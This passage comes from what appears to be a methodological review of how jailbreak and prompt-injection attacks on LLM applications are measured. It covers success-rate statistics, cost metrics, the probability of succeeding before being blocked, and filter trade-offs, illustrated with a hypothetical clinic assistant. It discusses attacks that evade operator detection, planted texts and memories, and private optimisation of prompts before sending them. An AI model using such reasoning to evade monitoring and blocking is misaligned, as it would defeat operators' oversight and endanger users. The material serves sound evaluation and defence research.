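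To test whether an attack transfers to a new application, an evaluator should vary the retriever and the model separately, because a text can reach the prompt and still fail to have the intended effect on the model. DGEA, for example, loses effectiveness with a mismatched embedding model, which is a failure of transfer at the retrieval stage. The evaluator can test the original pair, then change only the retriever, only the model, and finally both. Evidence of transfer is easy to overstate. Nie and colleagues report that their attack transfers well between rerankers, but the results they cite compare versions of the attack with parts removed, not different rerankers.

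A phrase that an attacker tuned on 100 questions may succeed less often on the next 100, even against the same application, so its success rate on the tuning questions isn't an estimate of its rate on new ones.

### How much could chance explain?

Even a valid ASR is uncertain when it comes from few cases. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent cases, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

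p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

With 25 successes in 50 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 36 to 64 percent. Halving its width takes four times as many cases.

The formula fails for success rates near 0 or 100 percent. If an attack never succeeds in 100 cases, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the application is proven safe. An attack with a true success rate of 3 percent would still fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so a rate of about 3 percent remains possible. The upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3 / n. The clinic would need around 3,000 cases without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1 percent.

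The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, has the same weakness. *AttackEval* uses it with 25 prompts per category. If all 25 pass a filter, every resample contains only passes, so the interval is 100 to 100 percent, although the true rate could be as low as about 89 percent. The Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

#### Repeated runs aren't new cases

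The Wilson interval still needs the right n. Monteuuis and colleagues count each pair of prompt and random seed as a case, and report 5,000 cases from 1,000 prompts and five seeds. Elsewhere they describe a set of ten prompts, which would give only 50 cases. Ten prompts seems more likely, since JailbreakBench, their stated source, has only 100 harmful requests. For PAIR's success rate of 80 percent, the interval is 79 to 81 percent with 5,000 cases and 67 to 89 percent with 50.

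Even 50 may be too many, because five runs of one prompt tend to have the same result. If each of N cases has R runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case, the results carry about as much information as

N × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. Ten runs of each of 100 questions give 1,000 results. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 182 cases, and no number of further runs would raise this above 200. Repeated runs do show how much the outcome varies on a given question, but they can't show what would happen on other questions.

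Pooling trials from different conditions can make a success rate look more precise than it is. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in industrial documents, reports 1,953 successes in 3,000 trials, or 65.1 percent. The formula for independent trials would give a margin of error of only 1.7 percentage points. But the trials reuse the same models, documents and attack texts, and results differ widely between conditions. Attacks that falsified the output succeeded in 74 percent of procurement trials and 97 percent of predictive-maintenance trials. The margin for new documents or a different mix of tasks would therefore be larger.

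#### Two attacks on the same questions

Testing both attacks on the same cases makes comparisons more precise. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 questions and attack B succeeds on 50 of 100. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 24 percentage points, which includes zero.

If both attacks were run on the same questions, the evaluator can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where their outcomes differed. Suppose both attacks succeed on 48 questions, only A on 12, only B on 2, and neither on 38. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 14 questions with different outcomes would be as likely to favour A as B. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, so the evidence that A is better is fairly strong.

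The same totals can also come from much weaker evidence of a difference. If only A succeeded on 30 questions and only B on 20, the success rates could still be 60 and 50 percent, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time. Readers can't distinguish these situations using only the two ASRs, so papers need to publish the outcome for each question.

With several runs per question, the evaluator can average each attack's results on each question and then compare the averages question by question. For a confidence interval, the bootstrap should resample questions with all their runs, as He and colleagues did with requests. If ten questions about the same drug rely on one leaflet, attacks on those questions may succeed or fail together, so the bootstrap should resample drugs instead.

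## How can success, query cost and filter bypass be combined?

One attack on the clinic's assistant may succeed more often than another, but need more queries and get past the filter less often. Evaluators can compare such attacks in four ways. They can subtract a penalty for cost from the success rate, convert every cost into a common unit, calculate how likely each attack is to succeed before the operator blocks the attacker, or publish the numbers separately and let readers weigh them.

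### A success rate minus a penalty

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, lower an attack's score when it makes more calls to the target. For test case i, Sᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, Kᵢ is the number of target calls after the first, N is the most extra calls the attack can make, and c is the weight of the penalty. The score for the case is

Zᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ − c × (Kᵢ / N)²),

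and ASR-STEP is the average of Zᵢ over all cases. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2. A success on the first call then scores 1, a success halfway through the budget 0.95, a success that uses the whole budget 0.8, and a failure 0.

The table shows the results, in percent, of three attacks on 100 forbidden requests from JailbreakBench. GCG ran for up to 250 steps, PAIR for up to 20 and PAP for one.

| Model | GCG: ASR | GCG: ASR-STEP | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: ASR-STEP | PAP: both |
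|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0 | 45.3 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0 | 45.1 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 60.8 |

PAIR's three ASR-STEP scores are all exactly 0.8 times its ASR, which is possible only if every success carried the full penalty. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their runs, even though their definition has an attack stop at its first success. ASR-STEP therefore adds no information about PAIR beyond its ASR. On Zephyr, for example, the ASR-STEP of 48 percent can be calculated from the ASR of 60 percent without any call counts.

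Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR loses more than GCG because each of its iterations costs more, but the formula has no term for the cost of an iteration. PAIR loses more because they counted GCG's steps only up to the one that produced the best suffix, even though GCG also used its whole budget.

The penalty also depends on each attack's own limit. A GCG success at step 125 loses about 0.05, while a PAIR success after 20 calls loses 0.2. With a shared limit of 250, the PAIR success would lose about 0.001.

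The weight of 0.2 is arbitrary, and it decides some of the rankings. On Mistral, PAIR beats PAP by 31 to 25 percent on ASR but trails by 24.8 to 25.0 on ASR-STEP. With any weight below about 0.19, PAIR would still lead. On Vicuna, the two attacks change places at a weight of about 0.05. (With one run on about 100 requests, differences this small could be due to chance anyway.)

Menon and Cheng justify the penalty by arguing that each extra call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack, though they don't test a detector. If every call carries the same risk of detection, the squared penalty has the wrong shape. It is almost flat at first and then gets steeper, whereas the chance that the operator has caught the attacker rises fastest over the first few calls and then levels off. The penalty also ignores calls spent on failed attacks, which score 0 whether they stopped after one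 call or 250.

A penalised score makes the most sense when the weight is a real price, because readers can check it. Suppose a thief can sell a patient's record for $5, and each test case is an attempt to get one record. The average profit per case is $5 × ASR minus the price of a call times the average number of target calls per case, including failed cases. One attack succeeds in 60 percent of cases and averages 20 calls, and another succeeds in 50 percent and averages 5. The ranking still depends on the weight. At 2 cents per call, the first attack earns $2.60 per case and the second $2.40, but at 5 cents the first earns $2.00 and the second $2.25.

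### One unit for every cost

*Risk Under Pressure* borrows the idea of a "work factor" from cryptography, where it means the effort needed to break a system, and measures it in FLOPs. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs, and calculating gradients adds about twice that amount. The total for each attack step is the sum of the FLOPs used by the target, the judge and, if there is one, the attacker model. For GCG, each step also includes a gradient calculation and 128 trial prompts.

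A risk-compute curve plots the attack success rate (ASR) against the average FLOPs spent per request. The paper summarises each curve by the average FLOPs at which the attack first succeeds on 50 percent of requests. The table shows this figure in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with the ASR after ten queries in brackets. The JailBroken attack disguises the request in one of a few fixed ways, chosen at random.

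| Model size (parameters) | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

On the smallest model, the three attacks can't be distinguished by ASR, but GCG needs more than twice as much computation as JailBroken. The curves of ASR against computation can also cross. Against PAIR, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to break than the original at low computation but harder at high computation. ASR measured at a single budget would not show this reversal.

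The paper concludes that larger models resist GCG better, because attacking the largest model takes 20 times as much computation as attacking the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes far more computation. That could explain most of the increase, although the fall in ASR from 99 to 73 percent suggests that some of the resistance is real.

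The FLOPs total also includes computation that an attacker may not have to supply. When an attacker sends messages to a company's application, the target model runs on the company's hardware. The total also counts the evaluator's judge, which a real attacker may not need. For JailBroken on the smallest model, even ten replies of 320 tokens would take only 3.2 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the reported 8.2 TFLOPs. The reported total is itself doubtful, because the paper gives the judge's average input as at least 1,800 tokens, and by the paper's own formula a single call to the 8-billion-parameter judge would then take about 29 TFLOPs.

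The main objection, from He and colleagues, is that measuring computation does not show how exposed the attacker is to the target. Repeated adversarial queries can lead to rate limits, warnings and a suspended account. In one test, *Risk Under Pressure* optimised suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and then sent them to Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15 percent of requests within ten queries. The target's operator could not have observed the optimisation.

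Suppose two attacks each use 400 TFLOPs, but one sends the clinic a single message and the other sends 20. If each message carries a 5 percent risk of getting the sender blocked, the second attacker has a 64 percent chance of being blocked. Computation is a better measure than message count when the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it privately, because nobody can block that attacker and the main obstacle is the computation required.

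### The chance of succeeding before a block

A joint probability puts success, the number of queries and detection into one figure without an arbitrary weight. The following model is only an illustration. Each query succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker blocked for good with probability d, or does neither. To succeed on query b, the attacker needs b − 1 queries that do neither, followed by a success, which has probability (1 − p − d)^(b − 1) × p. Adding these up for every query from 1 to B gives

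P(success within B queries) = p / (p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)^B].

Suppose attack A is effective but conspicuous, with p = 0.10 and d = 0.10. Attack B is weaker but much harder to notice, with p = 0.02 and d = 0.002. The table gives each attack's chance of success in percent.

| Queries allowed | A | B | A, with no blocking | B, with no blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 18 | 65 | 18 |
| 36 | 50 | 50 | 98 | 52 |
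| 100 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 87 |
| No limit | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Attack A does better than B with 10 queries but worse with 100, and B overtakes it at query 36. An evaluator who tested the attacks without blocking would rank A higher at every limited query budget. With no limit on queries, the chance of success is p / (p + d), so halving both p and d leaves that chance unchanged and makes the attack take longer.

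The model assumes that p and d are the same for every query and every test case. Attacks that adapt to replies violate this assumption, and so do test sets that mix easy and hard cases. The model also assumes that the operator blocks the attacker immediately and permanently. If attackers can open new accounts freely, then on average A needs two accounts and 10 queries per success, while B needs 1.1 accounts and 50 queries. A would then be better unless accounts are expensive.

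To estimate d, evaluators need runs in which the operator's real blocking rules are active, because a filter's bypass rate doesn't determine d. A filter that stops 60 percent of attack queries but has no consequences for the sender reduces p and leaves d at zero. Suppose evaluators run 50 test cases, each from a new account with a limit of 100 queries, and send 2,000 queries in total. The attack succeeds in 40 cases, the operator blocks the account in 4, and 6 reach the limit. The estimates are p = 40 / 2,000 = 0.02 and d = 4 / 2,000 = 0.002, the values for attack B. With only four blocks, d could plausibly be between about 0.0005 and 0.005, so B's long-run success rate could be between 80 and 97 percent.

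An operator's records of past attacks are another possible source, but they leave out attackers who were never caught, so an estimate of d based only on blocked accounts would be too high.

With enough test runs, evaluators can measure outcomes directly instead of using the model. For each budget, they can report the share of cases in which the attack succeeded before a block, the share in which the block came first, and the share in which neither had happened yet. The first share is ASR@B measured with blocking enabled, and it remains valid when p and d change during the attack.

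### Separate numbers, side by side

The fourth approach keeps the metrics separate. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Its framework, Security Cube, has seven attack metrics: success rate, stability over repeated attempts, three measures of how well an attack carries over to other models, cost in tokens and time, and "depth of disruption", which compares the target's internal activations for successful and failed prompts. It also has metrics for defences and judges.

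The table shows five of the 13 attacks run on ten models. Success is the average over the ten models. Transfer is the success rate of prompts written for one model and sent to another. Costs are averages per goal on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Success (%) | Transfer (%) | Tokens | Seconds | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6 | 32.3 | 5,682 | 48 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4 | 30.6 | 81,789 | 336 | 0.15 |
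| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7 | 43.4 | 444,005 | 668 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttack | 54.6 | 18.0 | 889 | 15 | 0.06 |
| PAIR | 50.2 | 28.4 | 74,162 | 112 | 0.31 |

No attack is best on every metric. ReNeLLM succeeds most often but has the worst instability score. LLM-Adaptive, which searches for prompts using the probabilities the model assigns to words, transfers best but uses 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttack. Xu and colleagues conclude that improving an attack in one respect often makes it worse in another.

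Metrics reported separately can still mislead. LLM-Adaptive's average success rate of 57.7 percent is far from its rate on any of the ten models, because the attack succeeded on 91 to 99 percent of requests for six of them and at most 5 percent for the other four. Security Cube includes a concentration index that measures how unevenly success is spread across models. If αᵢ is the success rate on model i, the index is the sum of the squares of αᵢ / (α₁ + … + α₁₀). It is 0.10 when success is spread evenly over ten models and 1 when a single model accounts for all of it. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, about the same as an attack that works equally well on six models and never on the other four. The index doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds, so an attack that succeeded on only 1 percent of requests for every model would get the best possible score, 0.10.

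Instability has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues made ten attempts at each of 12 questions, and most of the published values match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no outcomes. An attack that always fails therefore gets the same perfect score of 0 as one that always succeeds. The transfer ratio, which divides the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original one, is highest for DrAttack, at an average of 2.62, even though its prompts succeed on only 11.4 percent of requests when transferred. The average is apparently high because DrAttack succeeded on just 2.5 percent of requests for one of the original models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and dividing by such a small number gives a very large ratio.

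A filter can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Without a defence, PAIR succeeded on 79.5 percent of requests to Mistral and ActorBreaker on 76 percent. Xu and colleagues added Hidden State Guard, which screens prompts by the activations they cause inside a model. From the reductions they report, PAIR's success rate fell to about 3 percent and ActorBreaker's to about 52 percent. An evaluator who reported only success without a filter and the filter's average performance would miss this reversal, so the table needs a success rate for each combination of attack and filter.

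*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reports results by defence and by number of attempts. In its tests on GPT-5.2, the evaluator could try five of the 30 attacks on each request. One strategy ordered the attacks by past success, and another had a language model adjust that order to suit the request. The benefit of the adjustment depended on both the defence and the number of attempts. Against the Backtranslation defence, it raised success on the first attempt by 19 percentage points and success within five attempts by 5. Against LlamaGuard, the gains were 2 and 9 points. The paper counts the tokens used to choose the order separately from those used to attack.

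Reporting each metric separately suits a published benchmark, because its readers have different priorities. But a researcher with seven metrics can probably find one on which a favoured attack wins. Separate totals for success and filter bypass also don't show how often an attack does both, so the table should include the end-to-end success rate with the filter on.

### Matching the combination to the attack

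An attacker who wants one particular patient's record fits the success-before-blocking model. One who wants as many records as possible doesn't stop at the first, so the natural measure is the number of distinct records obtained before a block. Suppose each query gets the attacker blocked with probability d before it returns anything, and otherwise yields r new records on average. The expected total after B queries is

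r × (1 − d) / d × [1 − (1 − d)^B].

A greedy attack that takes three new records per query, with a 5 percent risk of a block each time, would obtain on average about 23 records in 10 queries and 57 in 200. A cautious attack that takes one record per query, with a 0.5 percent risk each time, would obtain about 10 records in 10 queries and 126 in 200. In practice, the number of new records per query falls as the attacker runs out of new records to find, so evaluators should plot the measured count against the number of queries. The average should include runs that end in a block, with the records obtained before the block, because leaving them out would make the greedy attack look far better than it is.

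**Planted texts and memories** should be measured over users' sessions, because the attacker may never contact the application again. Blocking an account therefore achieves nothing, and the attack ends when somebody finds and deletes the text. The formula for success before a block still works if B is the number of users' sessions, p is the chance of a harmful action in each session and d is the chance in each session that somebody deletes the text. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.001, the chance of at least one harmful action before the text is deleted is 95 percent, and the expected number of harmful actions is p / d, or 20.

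Which of these two figures matters more depends on the harm. If the clinic's assistant could send a diagnosis to a stranger, the chance of at least one harmful action may matter more than the expected number. If the clinic adds a filter that stops half of the harmful actions, the expected number falls from 20 to 10, but the chance of at least one falls only from 95 to 91 percent. Finding planted texts ten times as fast would instead reduce the expected number to 2 and the chance to 67 percent. Hijackings that also complete the user's own task probably have a lower d, so evaluators should count them separately, in addition to reporting utility under attack. They should also report the attacker's budget of planted texts and any queries used to test them separately, because neither is a user session.

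Attacks that generate prompts automatically often have a private stage and a public one. An attacker might develop prompts on a downloaded model with a copy of the filter, then send the best ones to the clinic. It makes sense to measure the private stage in computation or money and the public stage by success before a block. A single total would hide the attacker's main choice, which is how much private work to do in order to send fewer messages.

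### Where lost usefulness enters

If two attacks face the same filter on the same application, the filter's effect on legitimate users is the same for both, so it can't change which attack is more dangerous. That effect matters when an operator compares filters or blocking rules, because the operator can make almost any attack fail by blocking users more readily.

Suppose the clinic's filter flags attack queries at the rates used for d in the earlier example, and wrongly flags one legitimate message in 2,000. The clinic could block an account after its first flag or its third. The table shows, in percent, each attack's chance of eventually succeeding and a receptionist's chance of being locked out within 1,000 messages. These figures assume that flags are independent and that a flagged query fails.

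| Blocking rule | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds | Receptionist locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 50 | 91 | 39 |
| Third flag | 88 | 99.9 | 1 |

The stricter rule would stop attack A half the time, but it would lock out about two in five receptionists. Neither rule is very effective against attack B. Subtracting lockouts from prevented attacks would again weight the two arbitrarily. The clinic could instead set a limit, such as locking out at most 2 percent of staff a year, and choose the rule that stops the most attacks within that limit.

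Like NotInject, the usefulness test has to include messages that a filter might mistake for attacks. Xu and colleagues measured lost usefulness with questions about logic, mathematics and American football, and found that Hidden State Guard had little effect on accuracy, but few of those questions resemble attacks. A harder test would be a doctor's question about the lethal dose of a drug, which the clinic's assistant has to answer.
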